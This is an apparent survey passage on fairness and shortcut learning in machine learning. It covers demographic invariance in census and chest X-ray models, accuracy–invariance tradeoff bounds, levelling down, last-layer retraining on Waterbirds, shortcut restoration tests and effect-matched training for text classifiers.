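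An adversary that performs at chance is therefore no evidence that adaptation has worked. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states that a single classifier must also be able to do well on both domains after alignment, which requires similar label shares. But similar shares are not enough, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that successful adaptation often rests on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

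Imani and colleagues keep the representation fixed instead of aligning the two sources. They adjust a linear classifier so that its predictions on the target images vary mainly along the directions in which those images vary most. In many datasets, the labels also vary mainly along these directions. When only 10% of one digit's images remained, this method scored 82.7%, against 75.4% for a linear classifier without adaptation. Both this method and DANN used 100 labelled target images to choose their settings, so neither result shows what engineers could achieve without target labels.

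## Making representations independent of sex or race: census records and chest X-rays

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray even when doctors cannot, and networks trained only to detect diseases also produce representations that differ between demographic groups. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) discusses the worry that a model could use race or sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Engineers can try to prevent this by making the representation independent of group membership, aligning groups of people in the same way as collections of images. When the groups have different base rates, however, this forces the model to make mistakes, and a small group can bear nearly all of them.

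### What each kind of invariance guarantees

Marginal invariance means that p(z | a) = p(z), and class-conditional invariance means that p(z | y, a) = p(z | y), where z is the representation, a is the group and y is the true label.

If the last layer and the decision threshold are the same for everyone, a prediction depends only on z. Under marginal invariance, every group then has the same distribution of scores, so the same share of each group receives a positive prediction. Under class-conditional invariance, this holds only among people with the same label, so the model detects the same share of sick patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones.

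Even perfect predictions violate marginal invariance when base rates differ, as in Makar's sample of X-rays, though they satisfy class-conditional invariance. The conflict with marginal invariance grew in simulations as Petersen and colleagues added diseases whose rates differed between groups, because the correct labels alone then identified a patient's group more accurately. A probe that predicts sex from a representation may therefore be relying on the diagnosis, much as the probes for negation relied on main-task features.

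Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that both kinds of invariance are also stricter than the fairness criteria they guarantee. For example, two groups can have equal positive rates at one threshold even if their scores have quite different distributions.

### The minimum error under marginal invariance

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that equal positive rates force the error rates of two groups to add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The proof takes a few lines. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates, e₀ and e₁ the error rates, and r the share of positive predictions, which is the same in both groups. If r is above a group's base rate, the surplus predictions are false alarms. If r is below it, the model misses at least the shortfall. Each group's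 error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and r, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference. This bound applies to any model and any training method, and it can be relaxed only by giving up some of the equality. If the positive rates differ by Δ, the minimum drops to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ. The bound for aligned data sources uses the same idea but is looser.

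### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the arithmetic is the author's own. Suppose that 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have a positive label, and that the second group makes up 10% of the population. The evidence is good enough for a perfect predictor. With equal positive rates, the two error rates must add up to at least 60%, and the choice of r determines how the groups share them:

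| Positive predictions in each group | Errors in the first group | Errors in the second group | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 54% |

Training that minimises the overall error produces the first row. The model flags 20 of every 100 people in the second group although 80 are positive, so it misses three quarters of the positives. The missed people are aligned examples, because membership of the second group correctly points to a positive label. The model gets every conflicting example right in both groups, so checking only those examples, the usual "minority" in work on shortcuts, would not reveal the errors.

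The middle row satisfies *accuracy parity*, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses as an alternative to equal positive rates. Accuracy parity requires only that both groups have the same error rate, so a perfect predictor satisfies it. Imposing it together with equal positive rates would raise the overall error here from 6% to 30%.

### The frontier between accuracy and invariance

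The bound concerns decisions, but a similar limit holds for the information in a representation. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, assume that the input determines both the label Y and the group A. They prove that a representation independent of A can contain at most

H(Y) − |π₀ − π₁| · H(A)

of information about the label. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(A) is 1 for two groups of equal size and 0.47 for a split of 90% to 10%. In the worked example, the representation loses at least 0.28 of the label's 0.83 bits. With equally large groups, it would lose 0.6 of 1 bit.

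It may seem odd that the loss is smaller when one group is small. Zhao, Dan and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve invariance by making more errors on the smaller group. A representation that reaches the limit in the worked example shows how. It uses three codes and gives them to 20%, 60% and 20% of each group:

- Everyone with the first code is positive.
- Everyone with the second code is negative in the first group and positive in the second.
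- Everyone with the third code is negative.

The codes are independent of group, but for the middle 60% the label depends only on group. Nine in ten people with the second code belong to the first group, so the best guess for that code is "negative", which is wrong for everyone in the second group who has it.

At the other end of the frontier, a representation that preserves everything about the label must reveal at least as much about the group as the label does. Engineers can reach any point on the straight line between these two extremes by choosing at random which representation to use for each person. A representation that does worse than this line is therefore suboptimal, and Zhao, Dan and colleagues use this fact to test trained models.

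For predictions of a number, they derive a curved limit, which is exact when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the correlation between the attribute and the target is 0.6. Their formula then gives:

| Share of the attribute's variance that stays predictable | Largest share of the target's variance that stays predictable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% |

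The last part of the removal causes the largest loss. Going from 36% to 10% loses 10 points, and going from 10% to zero loses another 26.

### Census records and other tables

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five datasets of tabular records and two chest X-ray tasks. For the tabular data, they trained 1,800 models in four conditions: with the original base rates, with equal base rates, and with 50% or 75% of the positive examples removed from the group with fewer. To align the groups, they used fair normalizing flows, which learn reversible transformations that give the groups similar distributions. They chose this method because several more common methods had failed to remove group information.

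The next table shows the results after the researchers removed half of one group's positive examples. As in the earlier X-ray experiments, the scores measure how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The gap measures how much the groups differ in the shares of positives and negatives that the model labels correctly.

| Prediction | Base rates | Score: ordinary | Score: marginal | Score: class-conditional | Gap: ordinary | Gap: marginal | Gap: class-conditional |
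|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 6% of women, 31% of men | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | 20% of women, 62% of men | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| High rate of violent crime | 15% and 69% of communities with fewer and more Black residents | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Default on a loan (Taiwan) | 12% of women, 25% of men | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
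| Reoffending within two years | 24% of white and 54% of Black defendants | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Marginal alignment lowered the score on every dataset and widened the gap in error rates on four of the five. The effect was largest on the Dutch census, where the difference in positive rates fell from 0.30 to 0.01, as intended, but accuracy dropped from 82% to 64%. On average, the model overestimated women's chances of a high-level occupation by 22 points and underestimated men's by 22, giving both groups a mean prediction of about 41%. The additional errors were therefore probably false positives among women and missed positives among men, which are errors on the aligned examples in each group.

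Roughly half of this loss came from aligning the whole representation, which was not necessary for equal positive rates. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the model's final output on the Dutch data, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81 instead of 0.71, with a similar gap in error rates (0.26).

Class-conditional alignment lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 and narrowed the gap on every dataset except the crime data, where the test set has only 400 communities and the results varied a lot between runs. But a table of individual runs in the paper's appendix reports larger gaps for the same condition: 0.06 to 0.07 instead of 0.03 for the Dutch census, and 0.41 to 0.48 instead of 0.08 for income, which would be worse than ordinary training. The figures for marginal alignment agree in both places, so the evidence against marginal invariance is stronger than the evidence for class-conditional invariance.

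Equalising the base rates in the training data avoids the conflict only if the base rates are also equal in the data the model is used on. A group's representations are a mixture of those for its positive and its negative members, so the mixture changes when the base rate does. Parikh and colleagues trained models on equalised data and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. After marginal alignment, the difference in positive rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. After class-conditional alignment, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, because the distribution within each label had not changed.

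### Chest X-rays

The X-ray experiments used CheXpert, a large collection of chest images. One task was to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and the other cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the group. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive images of women, which left base rates in the test set of 21% for women and 31% for men for edema, and 9% and 16% for cardiomegaly. They trained 60 models with alignments of different strengths. The results for edema were:

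| Alignment | Score for edema | Gap in positive rates | Gap in error rates | Score for recovering sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.978 |
| Marginal, weak | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.693 |
| Marginal, moderate | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.631 |
| Marginal, strong | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.623 |
| Class-conditional, moderate | 0.837 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.613 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 0.834 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.596 |

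Marginal alignment did far less harm on the chest X-rays than on the census records. At full strength it lowered the score by only about 0.01. It also narrowed the gap in error rates, though the gap was smallest at moderate strength and widened again with stronger alignment. The gap for cardiomegaly followed the same pattern, at 0.092 without alignment, 0.010 with moderate marginal alignment and 0.051 with strong.

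This may be because edema is more common in one sex, so a model with the same error rates for both would still flag it more often in that sex. The difference in positive rates equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the shares of images with and without edema that the model flags. A classifier of this quality might flag 77% of the images with edema and 25% of the others. Its positive rates should then differ by about 0.10 × 0.52, or 0.05, which is what strong class-conditional alignment produced. The ordinary model's difference was almost three times as large, so it exaggerated a real difference between the sexes. Moderate marginal alignment removed most of the exaggeration, while strong marginal alignment also removed the real difference.

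The smaller difference in base rates also helps explain why accuracy fell so little, since it allows a much lower minimum error than the 42-point difference in the census data. Another reason is that the alignment had not removed all the information about sex.

### Incomplete removal

No method in the main experiments made the representation fully independent of the group. On the tabular data, the best probes still scored 0.52 to 0.58 at predicting group membership after marginal alignment, where 0.5 is chance. On the X-rays, they scored 0.62 to 0.64 even with alignment at full strength.

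Adversarial training removed much less information about sex. Parikh and colleagues trained X-ray models against an adversary at eight different strengths, and probes could still recover sex with a score of about 0.95. The gap in error rates for edema was still only 0.03, so a small gap is not evidence that a model has stopped encoding sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier work reported benefits from removing demographic information because the removal had failed and the training had only a mild regularising effect.

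They also compared 51 configurations of various methods on the original edema data, with one run each. Some of the results were:

| Method | Score for edema | Score for recovering sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Compressing the representation, no alignment | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Penalty on differences between the groups' distributions | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
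| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| The same output for everyone | 0.500 | 0.502 |

LEACE barely reduced diagnostic performance, but non-linear probes could recover sex as easily as before. Obliviator hid sex almost completely but lowered the score for edema by more than 0.08. Hiding sex isn't enough by itself, because a model with a constant output does so perfectly. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from single runs, but they fit the curved frontier, where the last part of the removal reduces performance the most. So the small loss in the main X-ray experiment doesn't show that the loss would stay small if removal were complete.

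### Calibration

Doctors often need a probability as well as a yes or no. A model is *calibrated* for a group if about 30% of the members it gives a 30% risk have the disease, and likewise for other risk levels. Under marginal invariance, a model gives both groups the same average risk, so it can't be calibrated for both if their base rates differ.

Class-conditional invariance generally rules it out too. Suppose a representation is four times as common among patients with edema as among those without it, in both sexes. For the sex with a base rate of 20%, the odds of edema are 1 to 4 before the X-ray and 1 to 1 after it, so the risk is 50%. For the sex with a base rate of 31%, the same representation implies a risk of 64%. A model that does not know the patient's sex has to give the same risk estimate in both cases.

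On the edema images, the ordinary model's average predicted risk was correct for women and about 1 point too low for men. Strong class-conditional alignment made it 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. With strong marginal alignment, the errors were 7 points for women and 3 points for men. Petersen and colleagues conclude that class-conditional invariance is too strict, because a model can have equal error rates at its threshold and still be calibrated.

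### Hidden differences in severity

A label such as "edema" covers mild and severe cases, and the mix can differ between groups. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) notes that people with poor access to health care tend to seek help later, when their disease is more advanced. Class-conditional alignment still requires sick patients in every group to have the same distribution of representations.

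Suppose that 75% of the sick patients in one group and 25% in the other have a severe form of the disease. If the representation marks 75% of the sick in the first group as severe, it must also mark 75% of the sick in the second. At most 25 of every 75 patients it marks in the second group are severe cases, so at least two thirds have the mild form. The error rates for "sick" and "healthy" can still be equal across the groups, and the measured accuracy need not change. The harm appears only when someone uses the score to decide who needs treatment first.

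Alignment can therefore also cause the unequal treatment it was supposed to prevent. Two patients with the same mild disease get different representations because they belong to different groups. Petersen and colleagues argue that the original worry was instead whether changing a patient's sex, with everything else held fixed, would change the diagnosis. Requiring the diagnosis to stay the same still allows predictions to correlate with sex. This requirement is hard to test on medical images because sex affects anatomy and the course of many diseases, and researchers would have to decide which of these effects to hold fixed.

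### Levelling down

A model can also reach equality between groups by getting worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for lowering performance in a better-off group only to narrow a gap. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still narrow the gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Black patients gain nothing from this, and some white patients lose the chance of an early diagnosis.

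Standard methods tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's because they try to equalise the groups with the smallest loss of overall accuracy. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In each case the measured rate rose in the disadvantaged group and fell in the advantaged one.

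Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained image classifiers on celebrity photographs with a penalty on differences between men and women in the share of positive examples the network recognised. As the penalty grew stronger, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell in every group, including the worst-off one. They attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network can label its training images almost perfectly, so the groups are already equal there and the penalty has nothing useful to correct. The differences arise on new images, and the penalty reduces them by making the network less accurate overall.

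Ferrante and Echeveste point out that replacing some of a model's predictions with random ones always shrinks the gap between groups. If a model is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, replacing half of its predictions with coin tosses lowers these figures to 70% and 65%, which halves the gap. Something similar happened in Parikh and colleagues' results on income data. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the marginally aligned model gave hardly anyone a positive prediction, so its gap in error rates was only 0.06, compared with 0.40 at the threshold chosen on validation data.

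Levelling down is avoidable, unlike the minimum error that follows from unequal base rates. Zietlow and colleagues generated additional, more varied training images for whichever group was doing worst, and that group's accuracy rose. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers the system must find, instead of capping the difference between groups. At the very least, researchers need to report each group's results separately. In their main results, Parikh and colleagues report only overall scores and gaps, so readers can't tell from these whether class-conditional alignment helped the worse-off group or only harmed the other one.

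### When removal can help

Whether removing demographic information can raise accuracy depends on where the model is used. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, divide an image's features into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these could be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a removal effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses no information that helps with the test data.

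They prove that no removal can be both if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary model keeps the group features only if they help predict the label in training. If so, they also help on the test data, and removing them must make its predictions worse. The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data, which ignores every feature it doesn't need. Real models can rely on redundant features, as Khani and Liang showed for small training sets, and deleting such a feature sometimes reduces errors, so the theorem does not rule out gains for an imperfectly trained network.

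Jones and colleagues found no such gains in practice when they trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and demographic attribute. When training and test data had the same distribution, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations.

They then biased the training data in three ways and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how the disease looked in that group's images and a network could easily recognise the group. It helped little when the groups differed in base rates or in how annotators had labelled them. When the group was hard for a network to recognise, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. A plausible reason is that obvious group features are separate from the signs of disease, while faint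 ones overlap with them.

All these comparisons assume the test labels are correct. Jones and colleagues note that when test data are biased, a model scores better by reproducing the bias, as happened with the toxic comments. Petersen and colleagues also accept that equal positive rates can be a sensible goal when an institution is distributing something scarce, though usually not when it is predicting a disease.

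### Removing only the excess

Defenders of removal can reply that ordinary models encode far more about sex or race than the task requires, and the X-ray results support this. Weak marginal alignment lowered the score for recovering sex from 0.978 to 0.693 but lowered the score for edema by only 0.004. Compressing the representation without any alignment had a similar effect. Most of the information about sex was evidently of little use for diagnosing edema, and Parikh and colleagues themselves recommend reducing it to the smallest amount that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

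*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports a recent success of this kind. Its method separates disease features from demographic ones and discourages correlation between the two. It substantially reduced disparities between groups and largely preserved diagnostic performance. Without the part that discourages correlation, the gap in error rates rose from 10.9% to 17.7%. Even with the full method, a classifier could still predict three demographic attributes from the disease features with accuracies of 69%, 83% and 59%. The method therefore reduced the demographic information without making the representation invariant, and the frontier suggests that this kind of partial removal lowers accuracy least.

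## Keeping the feature but relying on it less: birds on land and water backgrounds

A model can keep a shortcut in its representation but rely on it very little. Its predictions depend on how much weight the last layer gives each feature, and engineers can change these weights without changing the rest of the network. In a standard test on bird photographs, changing the weights raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.

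### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built this test, called Waterbirds, by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflicting) |
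| Waterbird | 56 (conflicting) | 1,057 (aligned) |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images of each kind of bird. After ordinary training, a network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When training was stopped early, the average was still 93.8%, but the worst group scored only 6.7%, as expected if the network learns the shortcut first. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training therefore varies a lot between studies (from 12% to 75% in those below), and only comparisons within a study mean much.

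### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheap correction:

1. Train the network on all the training images in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Draw a set of held-out images with equally many from each group. The smallest group determines how many.
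4. Train a new last layer on the representations of these images.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws and average the resulting weights. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those on unneeded features toward zero.

In the balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird, so using it does little to improve the new layer's predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the original network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network misclassifies a waterbird on land when the background outweighs the bird, and retraining changes their relative weights.

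They tested the method on four datasets. The averages count each group in proportion to its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 94.2% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Celebrity photographs (blond hair) | 95.3% | 91.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (contradictions) | 82.8% | 82.1% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
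| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 92.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The averages imply that accuracy on the aligned Waterbirds images fell by roughly four to five points. The loss was small because the birds themselves are easy to recognise.

Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train whole networks for the lowest loss on the worst-off group. On Waterbirds, it did about as well as last-layer retraining, with 93.5% accuracy on average and 91.4% on the worst group. But it requires group labels for every training image, while last-layer retraining requires them only for the held-out images.

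### What the network had already learned

Retraining the last layer can work only if the frozen layers already represent the core features. To check whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
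|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost equally well, however strong the shortcut had been in training. Even the network trained without any conflicting images scored 94%. But the last row shows that a network trained without any backgrounds did little better on ordinary images than one trained with misleading backgrounds, presumably because it had never learned to ignore backgrounds.

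Much of this knowledge about birds, however, came from earlier training on ImageNet photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds and fitted only a new last layer to the balanced images. It scored 88.2% on its worst group. Networks trained on Waterbirds before last-layer retraining reached 94% if they started from ImageNet weights, but only 56% if they started from random weights. On the celebrity photographs, the same comparison gave 88% and 86%, so there the network learned most of what it needed from the biased data.

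Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of networks trained with group DRO. Before retraining, group DRO scored 90.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. Afterwards, group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training 91.1%. Group DRO had evidently improved the last layer and not the features below it. *HSFM* (2026) also starts from the idea that failures often come from the decision rule on top of the features rather than from missing information.

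### Why retraining works

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* first tests an explanation based on *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. Under this explanation, the majority group determines where that point lies, and held-out images let a new last layer find a fairer boundary because their representations have not collapsed.

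The evidence was against this explanation. Representations did not collapse even when training ran three times as long as usual. The new last layer also approached the maximum-margin boundary too slowly to explain the gain, and a group's margin in the held-out set was a poor predictor of its accuracy on test images.

The balance of the held-out set explained the results much better. A further experiment varied the size of the conflicting groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the aligned ones, independently in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on data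 with the same balance. Average accuracy changed little.

The earlier reports of improvement with no drawback fit this account. On Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images had come from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best. It remains unclear why ordinarily trained models learn core features that they hardly use.

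### Bringing the shortcut back

Last-layer retraining leaves the background in the representation by design. Other methods change the whole network, and their higher worst-group accuracy might suggest that they have removed the shortcut. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, tested this by amplifying whatever was left of the shortcut and checking whether the old errors returned. Their test has three steps:

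1. *Find.* Among examples with the same label, compute the difference between the mean representations for the two values of the shortcut. Before doing so, remove half of each representation's component along the direction that separates the labels. Call the resulting direction *u*, with length one.
2. *Gate.* Keep *u* only if it separates the two groups clearly enough and each has at least 20 examples.
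3. *Restore.* Amplify each test example's deviation from its label's mean μ along *u*, and pass the result to the unchanged last layer:

h′ = h + β (u · (h − μ)) u.

With the default β = 2, the deviation along *u* triples, so a waterbird whose representation leans towards "land background" leans three times as far.

Lu and Ji applied the test to Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, and pictures of small and big dogs taken indoors and outdoors. The methods they tested included four adapted from *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove something specific that a trained model has learned. The adapted versions are meant to change the representation so that, among examples with the same label, it can't be used to predict the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplification for two of these four methods and four other ways of training.

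| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Whole network trained on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| Unlearning (A-NegGrad+) | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
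| Unlearning (A-SSD) | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

On the celebrity photographs, A-SSD had looked as good as last-layer retraining, but amplification lowered its accuracy by 48 points, about twice the drop for last-layer retraining. Only the network trained on balanced groups kept nearly the same accuracy on every dataset.

Among birds with the same label, a linear probe identified the background with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.6% on average after the corrective methods. The figures for the other two datasets were just as close. Gains in worst-group accuracy therefore generally did not mean that a method had removed the shortcut from the representation. Last-layer retraining could not have removed it, because it doesn't change the representation. The unlearning methods, however, failed at their stated aim of removing this information.

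The restoration results are less certain because they depend on the settings. Amplifying random directions changed almost nothing, so the choice of direction does matter. But on the celebrity photographs, the average drop was 32 points with the default settings, 39 when the label direction was left in and only 2 when it was removed completely. Part of the damage may therefore come from disturbing the evidence for the label. Weaker amplification also did much less damage, with a drop of 4 points at β = 0.25.

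One result for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds can't be right as reported. Amplification raised the share of conflicting images that the model gave the background's label from 17% to 55%. Those answers are all errors, so accuracy must have been 45% or less in at least one conflicting group. Yet the reported worst-group accuracy is 72%. The method may be easier to undo than it appears from the table. In an extra test on skin photographs with artificial date stamps, amplification lowered the method's worst-group accuracy by 32 points.

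### When a leftover shortcut matters

A shortcut that the last layer ignores does no harm as long as the classifier is unchanged and new images resemble the test images. If the aim is to recognise waterbirds on land, accuracy on those images measures success directly. Keeping the background feature also avoids the kind of damage that closed-form erasure did to the evidence of disease in chest X-rays.

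Keeping the feature matters more if someone reuses the network. A new last layer trained on biased data can pick up the shortcut again, just as refitting a classifier after LEACE restored most of the gap between women and men. The errors may also return if the cue is stronger than it was in the test images. And if the aim is to hide an attribute such as sex, the representation has failed if a probe can read the attribute from it, whether or not the classifier uses it.

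Lu and Ji retrained the last layer of the A-NegGrad+ networks on both normal and amplified representations, to try to keep even an amplified shortcut from affecting its predictions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on normal images rose from 38.9% to 52.8%, and amplification no longer increased the errors caused by the background. On the celebrity photographs, the retraining lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 50.6%.

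### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

Engineers can also edit the representation instead of the last layer. Single units in a network usually respond to several features, so switching off those that respond to the background would also damage the core features. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, first separate the features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This small network converts a representation into a longer list of units, most of them near zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the representation from that list. Each unit tends to respond to one recognisable feature.

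They compute how strongly each unit's activity correlates with the presence of the shortcut in a set of annotated images. They then set the most correlated units to zero, reconstruct the representation and pass it to the original classifier. The results for ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds were:

| Units muted | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 82.7% |
| 1% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
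| More, up to about 70% | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Over 70% | Falling | Falling |

Accuracy thus began to fall only after most of the units were removed. This suggests that the classifier needs only a small share of them, and it means engineers don't have to find exactly the right number to remove. Null-space projection, by contrast, sometimes destroyed accuracy on the main task after a few steps.

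Muting may have lowered accuracy on aligned images even though the average rose. The test set had equally many images from each group, so half of them were conflicting, compared with 5% in the training data, and gains on those images could outweigh losses on aligned ones. Ahsan and colleagues also did not test whether a probe could still detect the background in the reconstructed representation, so muting may reduce the shortcut's influence without removing it.

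The benefit of muting depended on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, muting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 20.2% to 50.3%, but last-layer retraining with the same 200 annotated images per group reached 57.0%. This may be because AlexNet's representation mixes birds and backgrounds more thoroughly.

### Features with a real effect on the label

Some features mislead a model on a minority of examples but are still real evidence for the label. A film review that contains "8/10" is probably positive, and the rating helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous. Bansal and Sharma (2023) argue in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* that a model should rely on such a feature exactly as much as the feature affects the label. They define this effect as the average change in the label when the feature is added and the rest of the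 text stays the same.

An ordinary classifier *g* tends to overestimate this effect, because reviewers who give high ratings also write positive sentences. Bansal and Sharma correct the estimate with the classifier's own errors:

effect = average of [g(x, 1) − g(x, 0)] + average of α(x, t) · (y − g(x, t)).

Here *x* is the rest of the text, *t* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and *y* is the label. The weight α is positive for texts with the feature and negative for the others, and it is largest where the feature is present in a text that would not normally contain it. These texts best show the feature's own effect. In a test with a known effect of 50 points, where the feature conflicted with the rest of the text in 5% of cases, the classifier's estimate was off by 17 points and the corrected one by 1.5. For ratings in film reviews, the correction lowered the estimate from 72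 points to 53.

To train a model with the estimated effect, the method adds or removes the feature in each training text and changes some of the labels to match. Suppose the effect is 50 percentage points and 80% of the reviews without a high rating are negative. After adding a high rating to these reviews, the method would switch 62.5% of the negative labels to positive, which raises the share of positive labels from 20% to 70%. The altered texts count a tenth as much as the originals in training.

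For the film review experiment, Bansal and Sharma replaced high ratings with a marker and deleted low ones. The marker matched the label in 90% of reviews.

| Training method | All | Positive, marker (aligned) | Negative, no marker (aligned) | Negative, marker (conflicting) | Positive, no marker (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| Marker deleted | 78.7% | 76.7% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 69.3% |
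| Effect matched to the estimate | 89.4% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 15.3% | 43.3% |
| Effect set to zero | 89.3% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 33.3% | 46.8% |

Matching the estimated effect raised accuracy on both conflicting groups and left total accuracy about the same, while deleting the marker lowered total accuracy by 10 points. But setting the target to zero gave the same total accuracy as matching the effect and helped the conflicting groups more. Even the model with a target of zero kept using the marker, because the altered texts had so little weight. Its accuracy on negative reviews with a marker was only 33%. The experiment therefore supports partly reducing reliance on the marker more strongly than it supports the estimated effect as the right amount.

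The estimate did slightly better on online comments, where the feature was the word "kill". Total accuracy was 79.7% with the matched effect, 78.9% with a target of zero and 79.4% with ordinary training. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "kill" rose only from 5.8% to 10.1%. Group DRO raised it to 44.9% but lowered total accuracy to 73.2%.

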